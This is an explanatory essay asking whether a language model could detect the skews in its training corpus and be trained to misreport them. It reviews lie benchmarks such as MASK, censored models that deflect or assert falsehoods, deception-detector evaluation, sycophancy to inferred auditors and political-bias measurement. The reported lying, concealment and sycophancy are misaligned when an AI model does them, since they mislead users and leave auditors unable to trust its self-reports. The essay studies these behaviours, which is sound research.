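# Can an AI be trained to detect and misreport the biases of its training data?

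## What the question asks

A large language model is a computer program that learns to produce text from an enormous collection of existing text, such as web pages, books, news articles, forum posts and computer code. No such collection is a fair sample of what people think or how they write. It contains more English than most other languages, people who write online are better represented than people who don't, and on many disputed subjects one side has published more. A model may learn these imbalances and reproduce them when asked to summarise a political dispute or rank job applications.

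Finding the imbalances takes a lot of work. Developers rarely publish the text, nobody could read all of it anyway, and tests of the finished model cover a small part of its uses. Asking the model would take almost no effort. A user could type "did the text you learned from favour one side on this?" and, if the answer were reliable, skip the audit. But the answer might be unreliable, either because the model lacks the information or because it has the information and was trained to state something else.

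Asking models about themselves has worked poorly so far. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked twelve model configurations to predict their own behaviour on nine tests, such as how often they would abandon a correct answer when a user pushed back. Predictions made from a description of the situation had a correlation of +0.04 with the measured behaviour, which is close to zero. When the same question was about AI agents in general, the correlation was somewhat higher, at +0.16. These questions were about behaviour rather than training data, though, and a weak correlation doesn't show whether the models lacked the knowledge or withheld it.

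### How a language model is trained

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its weights, a very long list of numbers, determine the probability it assigns to each possible next token. Training means adjusting the weights.

Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most text. The model receives a passage and assigns a probability to each possible next token. An algorithm then adjusts the weights to make the actual next token slightly more probable, and repeats this over the whole collection. Nothing in the procedure marks a passage as true or representative, so the model readily produces views that appear often in the text.

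Post-training turns the result into an assistant, usually in two ways. Fine-tuning continues the same arithmetic on a much smaller set of requests paired with good answers. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, write its objective as maximising

$$\sum_{(x,y)} \sum_{t} \log P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where x is the request, y the example answer and y_t its t-th token: each token of the answer should become probable, given the request and the tokens before it. Preference training works from comparisons. The model writes several answers to one request, a person or another model picks the better one, and training makes answers of that kind more probable. At this stage a model can learn to avoid a subject, or to describe itself as neutral, whatever pretraining put into it. The training corpus is the text of all these stages together.

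Adjusting every weight of a large model takes a lot of computing power, so researchers often train a small add-on called a LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapter instead. The model's weights are stored in large tables of numbers, or matrices. Hu and colleagues freeze these and learn a correction to each by multiplying two thin matrices. One matrix in GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, has 12,288 rows and 12,288 columns, or about 151 million entries. A correction of rank two, which Hu and colleagues found can be enough, takes 2 × 2 × 12,288 = 49,152 numbers. One of the thin matrices starts at zero, so the adapter changes nothing until training begins, and subtracting the finished correction restores the original model. An experimenter can therefore give a model a known tendency and then remove it, leaving everything else unchanged.

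### Corpus, leaning, belief and report

People who say that a model "is biased" may mean any of several things, and it helps to give them letters.

- S is the corpus skew: the difference between the make-up of the training corpus and some stated reference point, such as a population survey or an even split.
- D is the measured leaning: the model's tendency as outsiders measure it from many of its answers.
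- B is what the model itself represents about S or D.
- R is the self-report, the sentence the user gets.

A model's answers can differ in bias from its training text. For example, preference training may even out the answers of a model whose pretraining text was lopsided. That model would be right to say that its answers are balanced, but wrong to say that its training text was. Anyone who asks a model about its bias therefore has to say whether they mean its answers or its training text.

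Detection means that B tracks S. B must match S, and it must also be true that B would have leaned the other way if the corpus had. A model that describes every corpus as English-heavy and Western will usually be right, but it hasn't detected anything about its own. A report is honest if R matches B and a misreport if R departs from B, regardless of whether B matches S.

In a hypothetical case, four fifths of the articles on nuclear power in a model's training data argue in favour of it, bias is measured against an even split, and a user asks which way the articles leaned.

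| Case | Model represents (B) | Model reports (R) | Report true? | Misreport? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate and honest | In favour | In favour | Yes | No |
| Mistaken but honest | Balanced | Balanced | No | No |
| Knowing and lying | In favour | Balanced | No | Yes |
| True by accident | Against | In favour | Yes | Yes |

The mistaken model and the lying model give the user the same sentence, and someone with the full corpus could prove it false without knowing which model had produced it. A model could also lie by saying something true, if it has its corpus backwards and has learned to state the reverse of what it represents. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception*, the most widely accepted definition of a lie is a statement that the speaker does not believe, made so that someone else will believe it. The statement need not be false.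 An auditor who only checked reports against the corpus would pass this model.

Real answers are often less definite than any row of the table. The model might change the subject, or reply that its corpus "contained articles on both sides", which is true but leaves out the four fifths. It might also say that it has no information about its training text. If B exists, that is also a false claim, but about B rather than S.

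Released models do all of this, at least on other topics. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) studied models from Chinese developers whose weights anyone can download. When asked about the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests or Falun Gong, the models refuse, deflect, leave out key facts or assert falsehoods. They also occasionally answer correctly, which is the reason to think they have the knowledge. For each of more than 1,500 facts, a grading model decided whether an answer mentioned it, did not mention it or contradicted it. This evidence bears on the step from B to R for facts of history and politics, but it does not show whether the same models represent anything about their own training data.

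### Honesty and accuracy

*Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) defines three properties that apply directly to this question. A system is truthful if it states only what is true, undeluded if it believes only what is true, and honest if it states only what it believes. A system that is both honest and undeluded is therefore truthful. A system that states nothing also meets the definition of honesty, so the definition does not count omission as dishonest.

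Evans and colleagues also describe a failure they call "strategic delusion". If training rewards a falsehood and also penalises dishonesty, a system can satisfy both pressures by coming to believe the falsehood. In the nuclear example, training a model to answer "balanced" might teach it to lie, or might overwrite whatever it had represented about the corpus. The user is misinformed either way, but the overwritten model has no misreport to detect. Evans and colleagues conclude that standards for AI should target truthfulness, because it is so hard to establish what a system believes. That is sensible for a regulator, but it does not help with the present question, which depends on the difference between an error and a misreport.

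*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known attempt to measure that difference. Ren and colleagues argue that many supposed honesty tests measure accuracy, so a model that knows more looks more honest. Each of the benchmark's 1,500 examples contains a checkable proposition (say, that the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%), a prompt that gives the model some incentive to state the opposite, and neutral questions about the same point. The model answers the neutral questions three times, and also answers two indirect ones if the proposition is a yes-or-no matter. If the answers agree, they count as the model's belief. A second model identifies the value each answer commits to, and a program compares the values.

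Under this scheme, a lie is a statement made under pressure that contradicts the belief elicited without pressure. Answers are compared with the facts only afterwards, to score accuracy, so a model that gives the same wrong poverty rate in both settings is inaccurate but has not lied. Evasive answers and cases with no consistent belief form a separate category. Ren and colleagues define lying as requiring an intention to mislead, but they build that intention into the scenarios and do not test for it.

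Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). Among ten prominent models of early 2025, all since superseded, the share of examples in which the model lied ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2. The automated labels matched hand labels on 86.4% of a validation set of 150, so small differences between models mean little.

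MASK leaves out omissions and matters of opinion. Excluding opinion matters less here than it might seem, because even though people disagree about whether nuclear power is a good idea, the share of a corpus that argues for it can be measured. The main problem is that MASK detects lying by comparing a model's answer under pressure with its answer to a neutral question. If training has made the false account the model's ordinary answer, it will give that answer both times and be scored as honest.

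Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), of Google DeepMind, argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that interrogation becomes unreliable precisely when a model is sustaining a lie. They also object that the model may be role-playing. One MASK prompt casts the model as a secret service agent whom the President asks about a security breach, and Gemini 2.5 Pro responded by writing a thriller scene with stage directions. It is doubtful that this was a lie to anybody. Their other objection is that a prompt can change what the model believes. When Gemini was told that it was Qwen, a rival model, it was very hard to persuade otherwise, which Smith and colleagues interpret as a changed belief about its own identity. Comparing answers across two prompts assumes that B is the same under both.

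### What "belief" means for a model

So everything depends on B, and some researchers doubt that B exists. Murray Shanahan, in *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022), argues that a simple question-answering system built on a language model does not, properly speaking, have beliefs; its basic function is to generate statistically likely continuations of text. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) defends a modest version of the opposite view, on which we may ascribe mental states to these models, much as people ascribe beliefs to animals, without claiming that those states equal human ones.

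Smith and colleagues use a working definition from the philosopher Daniel Dennett that avoids most of this. On this definition, a system has a belief to the extent that attributing the belief to it lets an observer predict what it will do. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, turned the idea into a test. They asked each model 16 differently worded questions about each of 500 cases in three fields: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the culprit in the party game Werewolf, and forecasting social science experiments. Some questions required a probability, others a decision or a bet. They then checked whether a single hidden number per case, inferred from some of the answers, predicted the rest.

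It did for highly capable models. Predictions ranked the outcomes correctly in roughly 80 to 95% of comparisons, where chance gives 50%. Weaker models did much worse. For the best models, asking once for a probability recovered over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to ask models directly. This doesn't establish that the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that they match how often the model is right. Smolin and Wilder concede that a sceptic can accept all these numbers and still reject the word "belief".

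The beliefs they measured are not very settled, however. In the two models they examined for this, about half the variation in stated probabilities on a given case came from which line of reasoning the model happened to write first. In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) used conversations designed to wear a model down. They found that models could be led to give up or suspend commitments as basic as 2 + 2 = 4, though newer models held out longer. Some models accepted Barcelona as the capital of Spain after the user appealed to their friendship.

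Here, a model "believes" something about its corpus if it holds information that consistently guides its answers to differently worded questions. This minimal definition is enough to define detection and misreport. It is harder to apply to beliefs about a training corpus than to beliefs about kidney disease, because so few of a model's decisions depend on what it believes its corpus contained. An observer has little besides the model's statements to infer the belief from.

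### The conditions for a yes

For the answer to be yes, all of the following must hold, and in the same model.

1. The training corpus departs from a reference point that someone has stated.
2. The departure leaves a trace in the model, in its answers or at least in its weights.
3. The model represents the skew, would have represented a different skew differently, and can use the information when it answers a question. Otherwise a false answer is only ignorance.
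4. Training makes the model report something that contradicts this representation, and does so dependably, not just in one conversation that went astray. Researchers have trained models to conceal information before, but mostly information that they had put there themselves.
5. The representation survives that training. If it does not, the model has become sincerely wrong.
6. Someone can establish both the skew and the representation from evidence other than the report. A model could meet the first five conditions without this one, but nobody would be in a position to say so.

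## What counts as a bias: the choice of reference point

Whether a corpus is skewed depends on the reference point, and changing the reference point can reverse the answer. Suppose that 90% of the texts in a training corpus that take a position on whether humans are causing climate change say that they are. If p is that share and r is the share that the reference point implies, the skew is S = p − r. Every figure in this table except the 50% is hypothetical.

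| Reference point | r | Skew in points | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even split | 50% | +40 | Towards acceptance |
| Opinion in a sceptical country | 60% | +30 | Towards acceptance |
| World population opinion | 75% | +15 | Towards acceptance |
| Expert consensus | 98% | −8 | Towards denial |

Another common standard, equal treatment of mirrored requests, has no reference point. A researcher asks a model for an essay on each side of a question and compares the two. This method can test a model's answers but not a corpus, because a corpus can't be prompted.

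Every possible reference point has a drawback. An even split between opposing views presents settled findings as open questions. If the reference point is public opinion, a corpus counts as biased when it contains fewer mistakes than the public makes. Expert consensus works well for the cause of global warming, but there is no consensus on how much people alive today should pay to limit it. A reference point from one country may not suit another. *Large Means Left* (Exler, Schutera and colleagues, 2025) scored models with the Wahl-O-Mat, an online tool that shows German voters which parties' positions match their own. The models sided mostly with left-leaning parties, and the larger models did so more strongly, but a position that is left of centre in Germany may not be left of centre in Texas or Tehran.

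### Is political neutrality defined at all?

Some political scientists would abandon the term "political bias" altogether. In statistics, bias is the difference between an estimate and the truth. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) points out that "political bias" uses neutrality as the reference point instead, and argues that the term can't be clearly defined because political neutrality has no clear definition.

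In *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue that no AI can be fully neutral, for three reasons. Moderate views, between left and right, are themselves a political position. Saying nothing favours whichever side is already stronger. Even the ideal of neutrality rests on particular values, such as tolerance and civility. Fisher and colleagues still want developers to aim for neutrality, citing the philosopher Joseph Raz's remark that it can be a matter of degree. They list eight ways to approximate it, including refusing to answer, presenting every reasonable view, and labelling an answer's slant.

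The argument shows that the political scale has no natural zero, but positions on that scale can still be compared. Celsius and Fahrenheit put zero at different temperatures, and the warmer of two rooms has the higher reading on both. Similarly, someone can say that a model is to the left of the average American voter without knowing where neutral is.

Aldahoul and colleagues take this route. They had 43 models vote on 1,221 bills from the US Congress, decide Supreme Court cases and answer 46 questions from a large election survey, then placed them on the same scales as the legislators, justices and voters who had done the same. Many models looked moderate overall, but only because their strong positions cancelled out. A model could be to the left of strong Democrats on one issue and to the right of strong Republicans on another. If such a model describes itself as moderate, the description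 is accurate on average but may be wrong on every topic a user cares about. The models were also answering in the role of a voter, judge or member of Congress, and Aldahoul and colleagues claim only that a model has a pattern of answers in that role.

### How steady the instruments are

The most popular instrument is the Political Compass Test, a web quiz whose 62 statements place people on an economic and a social axis. Its makers have published little about how they developed it, and one of its statements is about astrology. Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Only a Little to the Left*, compared it with political items from the World Values Survey, which social scientists have used for decades. They put 89 statements to eleven models in 30 ways, combining three versions of each statement with ten ways of asking, and had a classifier label the answers as agreeing, disagreeing or neutral.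 For statements on side d, left or right, the bias of model m is

$$\text{Bias}_{m,d} = P_{\text{agree},m,d} - P_{\text{disagree},m,d},$$

and the overall score is

$$\frac{\text{Bias}_{\text{right},m} - \text{Bias}_{\text{left},m}}{2},$$

which runs from −1 (left) to +1 (right).

The eleven models are now old, but the problems with measuring them remain. The two questionnaires ranked the models differently. Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.71 on economic issues and 0.6 on cultural ones. GPT-3.5 agreed with the Compass statement that people who refuse work shouldn't expect society's support, and also with the survey statement that government should do more to provide for everyone. The first answer counts as right-wing and the second as left-wing, though many people would agree with both statements. Wording mattered most for base models, which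 have had pretraining but no post-training. One version of Llama 2 scored moderately left when the prompt asked for its "opinion" and strongly right when the prompt asked it to "please respond". The models with post-training varied less, apart from GPT-3.5, and leaned left under most prompts.

The formula also has a built-in reference point. A model scores zero if it agrees equally with the left-wing and right-wing statements on the list, so the zero point depends on the list. A model that agrees with everything scores zero, as does one that always stays neutral. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) similarly notes that, in a Political Compass design that shuffles the answer format, a model that ignores the content of the statements ends up near the centre. A central score can therefore mean that the test detected very little.

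Changing the language of the questions can reorder the models. Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026), in *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, gave the Compass to five models in English, Spanish and French. In four or five of the ten possible pairs of models, depending on the axis and the language, the model further to the left in English was further to the right in Spanish or French. Some of these reversals were between models that were already close together. The broad pattern survived fresh translations, but individual shifts changed size and sometimes direction. Nadeem, Seth and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Beyond Borders*, also found different stances on the same statements, using a benchmark that covers 50 countries and 33 languages. However, Levy Yeyati and colleagues cite a study by Weeber and others that found hardly any differences between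 five Western European languages, using 239 statements from voting advice tools. How much language matters depends on the questionnaire and the languages compared.

The largest effect comes from who seems to be asking. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, gave six models the 500 survey questions on which Democrats and Republicans differ most. With no information about the asker, the models' answers were closer to those of Democrats on 70 to 77% of questions. Adding one sentence identifying the asker as a conservative Republican cut this to between 14 and 43%, while identifying the asker as a progressive Democrat raised it to between 85 and 93%. When Törnberg and Schimmel asked the models which answer the unidentified asker wanted to hear, the models picked the Democratic one 75% of the time. Models apparently treat the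 default prompt as coming from a left-leaning academic.

Törnberg and Schimmel infer that audits partly measure the model's guess about its auditor. They note in support that the models that started furthest left moved furthest right. This is weak support, because they measure movement from the starting point, so models that all ended up in a similar place would show the same correlation. The shift itself is hard to dismiss, and it weakens another common argument. *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) treats the number of papers that report a left-wing lean as convincing evidence that the lean exists. But papers that put the same kind of question in the same kind of prompt will share any error the prompt causes.

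All of this concerns D, the measured leaning, and not what a model represents about itself. It still affects how anyone could score a self-report, because a model that says "I lean left" may be right when a pollster asks and wrong when a Republican asks.

### Comparing mirrored requests

One way to measure bias without a neutral reference point is to compare how a model treats opposing sides. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test that uses 1,350 pairs of opposing requests, such as one for a persuasive essay supporting the Democrats' healthcare policy and one for an essay supporting the Republicans'. A grading model checks whether both responses have similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence. Three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would get a low score. Among models from late 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%,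 Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4.1 95%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 Maverick 66%. Anthropic adds that there is no agreed definition of political bias and that other measures might give quite different results.

Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, looked for subtle differences between paired responses, such as caveats or moralising that appear on one side only. When they asked GPT-5.5 for an attack on Christianity, it wrote a long one under ten headings, but when they asked for one on Islam, it declined and offered a narrower critique. No leading model reached 50% on their measure of consistent tone, and GPT-5.5 scored 38.0%.

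A model can get a good score for tone by hedging about everything, so Phan and colleagues added a second score, which they call Helpfulness Consistency. Only the tone score compares the two sides. Helpfulness Consistency is the average of the grader's separate ratings of each response, so it doesn't measure consistency. A model that helps one side fully and refuses the other gets the same score as a model that half-helps both.

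Deciding which requests mirror each other also involves choosing a neutral point, though less obviously. Phan and colleagues pair Obama with Reagan and socialism with capitalism, and a critic could object to either pairing. When they trained a model to be more consistent, they rewarded it for giving answers midway between a left-leaning and a right-leaning sample answer, both written by Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the midpoint depended on those two samples.

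A model that argues equally well for and against human-caused climate change is consistent, but an honest writer can't give both sides equal "strength of evidence". Anthropic's guidelines address this by calling for several perspectives where empirical or moral consensus is lacking, and for factual accuracy everywhere. This is sensible, and it means that which questions get symmetric treatment depends on expert consensus.

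### A developer's definition

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) sidesteps the question of where a model stands and defines bias as a set of faults in its answers. There are five:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the slant of the user's question
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side where "multiple, legitimate viewpoints exist"
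- refusing political questions without good reason

The test has about 500 questions, covering 100 topics with five slants each, from "liberal charged" to "conservative charged". GPT-5 grades the answers from 0 to 1, where 0 means no bias. OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors, whose worst scores were 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o. Even the reference answers that OpenAI wrote as examples of objectivity scored above zero.

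The company also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses show signs of political bias. The denominator is all responses, including recipes and computer code, so we can infer little from the figure about how ChatGPT answers questions on immigration. The definition is useful because it covers ordinary conversations, while a quiz covers only multiple-choice answers, and because an engineer can act on each fault. But the reference point is OpenAI's own standard of conduct, much depends on how "legitimate" is interpreted, and OpenAI used its own model as the grader.

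Assessments of GPT-5's bias differ widely but don't contradict each other, because each uses a different reference point. OpenAI called it near-objective on neutral and slightly slanted questions, and it scored 89% for even-handedness on Anthropic's test. In Törnberg and Schimmel's experiment, it leaned towards the Democrats by default but sided with them on only about 15% of questions when the asker was a conservative Republican.

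Definitions of this kind matter for self-reports because developers also train on them. Under OpenAI's third fault, a model is biased if it volunteers a political opinion as its own. Anthropic has trained Claude to answer so that nobody could identify it as liberal or conservative. Such training changes what a model reports about its leaning, but might leave the leaning, or the model's information about it, unchanged. Neither company's post describes a test of whether it does.

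### When accuracy and balance diverge

Giving two views equal space can misinform readers, who may take them to be equally credible. Fisher and colleagues call this "both-sidesism". If the evidence favours one party's view more often than the other's, an accurate model will look partisan when measured against an even split.

Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, tested whether training for truth alone produces a political lean. They trained reward models, which score answers during preference training, in three sizes on four collections of true and false statements, such as science questions and everyday facts, after removing the little political content they found. Each model then scored 13,855 pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements on the same topic. The left-leaning statements got higher scores on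 average in 11 of the 12 combinations of model size and collection, and larger models usually leaned further left.

The breakdown by topic doesn't fit well with the idea that the truth leans left. If facts were driving the result, the left lean should be especially strong on climate change, but in the truth-trained models the extra lean on that topic was too small to distinguish from zero. The lean was strongest on labour unions, where much of the dispute is about values, and right-leaning statements did better on taxation and the death penalty. Fulay and colleagues ruled out explicit political content and, for most of the datasets, simple differences in wording, but they didn't identify the cause. The models were small, and GPT-3.5 had written the political statements. Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment directly on newer models.

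Two later studies measure errors, which comes closer to separating a lean from a mistake. *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) uses 878 published economics findings on which supporters of government intervention and supporters of free markets would predict different results, such as the effect of a minimum wage on hiring. The published result matched the interventionist prediction in 57.7% of cases, so an even split would misdescribe this literature. Of 20 models, 17 were more accurate when the interventionists were right. The average gap was 8.5 points for closed models and 14.2 for open ones.

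That gap is weaker evidence of bias than it looks. A guesser who knew only the 57.7% figure, and picked the interventionist answer that often whatever the question, would be right on 57.7% of the interventionist findings and 42.3% of the others. That is a gap of over 15 points, yet the guesser's errors would fall equally in both directions. The direction of the errors is the better measure, and Lee and colleagues report that too. On a scale from −100 to +100, the models' errors leaned towards intervention by an average of 2.3 for closed models and 7.3 for open ones. The models therefore favour intervention modestly more than the evidence supports.

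*Directional Hallucinations* (2026) found a larger effect in a different task. When four models answered questions about right-leaning news articles, a classifier labelled 60 to 66% of their politically slanted fabrications as left-leaning. The reference point is the article itself, which is one of the least controversial choices, but the result also depends on how the classifier distinguishes left from right.

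### What "I have no political bias" could mean

Suppose the model whose corpus is 90% accepting of human-caused climate change represents that share correctly. A user asks whether its training text was biased on climate, and it answers "no". The answer is false if the reference point is an even split, but roughly true if it is expert consensus, and any remaining skew is then away from acceptance. If neither the user nor the model is using a reference point, the answer is neither true nor false, because there is nothing to compare the corpus with.

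A model could misreport bias using only true statements. If it has information that the user means bias relative to an even split, but answers by the standard of expert consensus without saying so, the user comes away with a false belief about the corpus. Training could produce this quite easily. A model that learns to judge "bias" by its own behavior, as in OpenAI's definition, could truthfully report that it has none when the user is asking about its training text.

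There are two ways to make this harder. The first is to ask about p without mentioning S. The question "What share of the texts on this subject accepted human causation?" has the same answer whatever anyone thinks about neutrality. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) similarly recommends that developers document what a corpus contains rather than aim for equal balance, which could mean including defenses of Nazism. The second way is to ask the model about bias on many topics and have it name its reference point each time. If it uses expert consensus on climate, public opinion on immigration and an even split on taxes, and reports no bias every time, it is probably choosing the reference point to fit the answer.

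## How a skew in the data shows up in the model

There is good evidence that training text is skewed and that the skew shows up in the model, although the evidence is less direct than some of the studies' summaries suggest. All of it concerns the text (S) and the measured answers (D), and nobody in these studies asked a model what it had learned from.

### From frequencies to tendencies

At each step of pretraining, the algorithm computes a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual next token. Suppose that a corpus contains many passages beginning "Nuclear power is", that a share p of them continue with "safe", and that the rest continue with "dangerous". If the model gives "safe" the probability q, its average penalty on these passages is

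$$L(q) = -p \log q - (1-p)\log(1-q).$$

The slope of this curve is (q − p)/(q(1 − q)), which is zero only when q = p. Training therefore pushes the model's probability towards the share in the text. If p is 0.8, a model that gives "safe" a probability of 80% has an average penalty of 0.50, while one that gives each word 50% has a penalty of 0.69. Further training would move the second model towards 80%.

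In a real corpus, few user questions appear word for word, so the model has to generalise from passages that resemble the question. The language, the tone and who seems to be speaking all affect which passages those are, so one corpus can produce different leanings under different prompts. The method of choosing words also affects the skew. A program that samples from the model's probabilities will turn an 80–20 split in the text into roughly an 80–20 split in the answers, but one that always takes the most probable word will turn it into 100–0.

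Mansour and Heckel (2024), in *Measuring Bias of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Bias Propagation Through Training*, tested how much of a corpus's make-up survives training. They used seven collections of English text, all filtered from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They trained a small model to tell three of the most similar collections apart, and it identified the source of 74.8% of passages, compared with 33.3% for guessing. On one pair of collections it reached about 87%, while two machine learning researchers averaged 63%. The collections differ in formatting, vocabulary and subject matter, and no single feature explains the result. When they removed the formatting, accuracy on that pair was still 72%.

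Mansour and Heckel then ran a classifier on text generated by models that had each learned from one of three collections. It identified the right collection 89.15% of the time, almost as often as for original documents from the same three (89.76%). When a model had learned from a mixture of sources, its random output reflected the proportions of the mixture closely enough to estimate them. So frequencies in the training text reappear in the output, at least for style and subject. But the result doesn't show that a model could identify its own source, because the classifier was trained on the original collections, while the models hadn't compared those collections with anything.

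### How far the text leans

Opinion is harder to count than formatting, but Tanise Ceron and colleagues tried to count it in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* They studied three models whose training text is public and doesn't overlap: OLMo 3 from the Allen Institute for AI, Falcon 2 and Pythia. They randomly sampled 500,000 documents from Dolma 3, OLMo 3's main pretraining corpus, and 200,000 from each of the other collections, except OLMo 3's preference data, which they processed in full. Removing code, mathematics and non-English documents left about 1.4 million. Two language models, Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4, labelled each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral, with Gemma breaking ties.

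| Text | Used for | Left | Right | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | OLMo 3, pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | OLMo 3, late pretraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon 2, pretraining | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pythia, pretraining | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| Fine-tuning examples | OLMo 3, post-training | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
| Preference data | OLMo 3, post-training | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

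On average, only 5.4% of pretraining documents and 2.46% of post-training documents took a political side. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every dataset, and the ratio was highest in the post-training data, at 6.28 to 1. That ratio is based on only 523 right-leaning documents in a sample of almost 145,000.

The ratio for Dolma 3 has a 95% interval of 1.73 to 1.82, but that interval covers only sampling error, and the labelling errors are larger. On 2,923 hand-labelled American news articles, the two models found 75% of the right-leaning articles but only 59% of the left-leaning ones. On 145 Dolma documents that took a side, they found 89% of the right-leaning documents and 81% of the left-leaning ones. Because the models tend to label left-leaning documents neutral, Ceron and colleagues suggest that the true skew may be larger than their ratios indicate.

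Other errors could work in the opposite direction. About 94% of the Dolma 3 sample was labelled neutral, compared with only 39% of the news articles in the test. With so much neutral text, even rare mistakes matter. If the models had mislabelled 1% of the neutral documents as left-leaning, those mistakes would make up about a quarter of the left-leaning total. The instructions to the models also list "estate tax" as a left-leaning term and "death tax" as a right-leaning one, although "estate tax" is the term used in American law.

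The most reassuring evidence comes from Ceron and colleagues' count of articles from news outlets with known leanings, which uses no classifier. By this measure too, left-leaning outlets had more articles in Dolma 3, Dolmino 3 and RefinedWeb. The direction of the skew is therefore fairly reliable, at least relative to an even split between the American left and right, but the exact ratios are not.

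The ratios are a limited guide to what a model learns, for two reasons. They count documents, but models train on tokens, so a long report has more weight in training than a short blog post, even though the ratio counts them equally. The ratios also reflect which subjects each side writes about, as well as its opinions. Left-leaning documents dealt more with minority rights and renewable energy, and right-leaning ones more with taxation, gun laws and Christianity. A model could learn from such a corpus that one side talks about guns more often, without learning to favour either side on guns.

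### What the correlations can bear

To connect the text with the models, Ceron and colleagues compared the two on eight policy issues, including migration, welfare, and law and order. GPT-5.4 mini judged whether documents supported or opposed each policy, and the stance of a corpus is

$$\frac{\text{supporting} - \text{opposing}}{\text{supporting} + \text{opposing}},$$

which runs from −1 to +1. These labels are noisy as well. Two human annotators agreed closely about environmental protection (a kappa of 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) but much less about financial policy (0.48). For the models' stances, Ceron and colleagues used 239 statements from European voting advice tools and collected 2,160 answers to each, by varying the wording and the instructions and asking repeatedly.

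The correlation between a model's stances and those of its training text averaged 0.88. It was highest for the fine-tuned OLMo 3 and its fine-tuning examples, at 0.96, and lowest for Pythia and the Pile, at 0.66.

Each of these correlations is based on only eight points, one per issue, so the intervals are wide. Falcon 2's correlation is 0.88, but its interval runs from 0.46 to 0.98. Pythia's interval, −0.09 to 0.93, includes zero because many of its answers were unusable. Pythia is a base model, and base models are bad at following questionnaire instructions.

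More issues would narrow the intervals, but the corpora would still resemble one another. The stances of the four pretraining collections had an average correlation of 0.96. If the OLMo 3 base model correlates at 0.92 with Dolma 3, and Dolma 3 correlates at 0.96 with some other corpus, then the model must correlate at 0.77 or higher with that other corpus, even though it wasn't trained on it. The study therefore can't show whether a model reflects its own training text or English-language web text in general. Correlation also doesn't measure the strength of stances, so a model whose stances were all exactly twice as strong as those of its corpus would still correlate perfectly with it. Ceron and colleagues acknowledge that the correlations don't show that changing the data would change the model.

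In *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?*, Xu, Santosh and colleagues (2025) used more data points and tested a rival explanation, that models reflect public opinion. They studied 32 US Supreme Court cases on which a survey had asked at least 1,500 Americans for their views. For each case, they searched five open corpora by keyword and had Llama 3 70B rate how strongly each document they found supported the court's decision. They then asked eight models for their views, 30 times per case.

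Two versions of OLMo, from a generation before OLMo 3, were the only models in the study known to have trained on exactly the corpus that Xu and colleagues examined. They correlated with it at 0.57 and 0.63, and significantly less with the public, Democrats or Republicans. The higher figure means the corpus accounts for about 40% of the variation between cases, which leaves room for other causes and measurement error. Llama 3's ratings matched human ones only moderately (0.68 on 80 documents), and some cases had few documents to rate, such as the 206 that the search on lethal injection returned from all of Dolma.

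The other models fit the pattern less well. Llama 3 70B was about as close to Democratic respondents as to the public corpus used as a stand-in for its training data. BLOOMZ, a multilingual model, didn't correlate significantly with either of its two stand-in corpora. GPT-4o correlated with three of the open corpora, although OpenAI doesn't disclose the model's training data. As with Ceron and colleagues' results, a match with a corpus doesn't prove that the model was trained on it.

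### Changing the text

An experimenter can avoid these problems by changing the training text and observing whether the model changes. Xu and colleagues note that Feng and others did this in 2023 by continuing to pretrain existing models. The most thorough recent example is in *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a set of six studies published in *Nature*. The studies focus on China, where the government sends newspapers scripted articles, so researchers can trace slanted text to its source.

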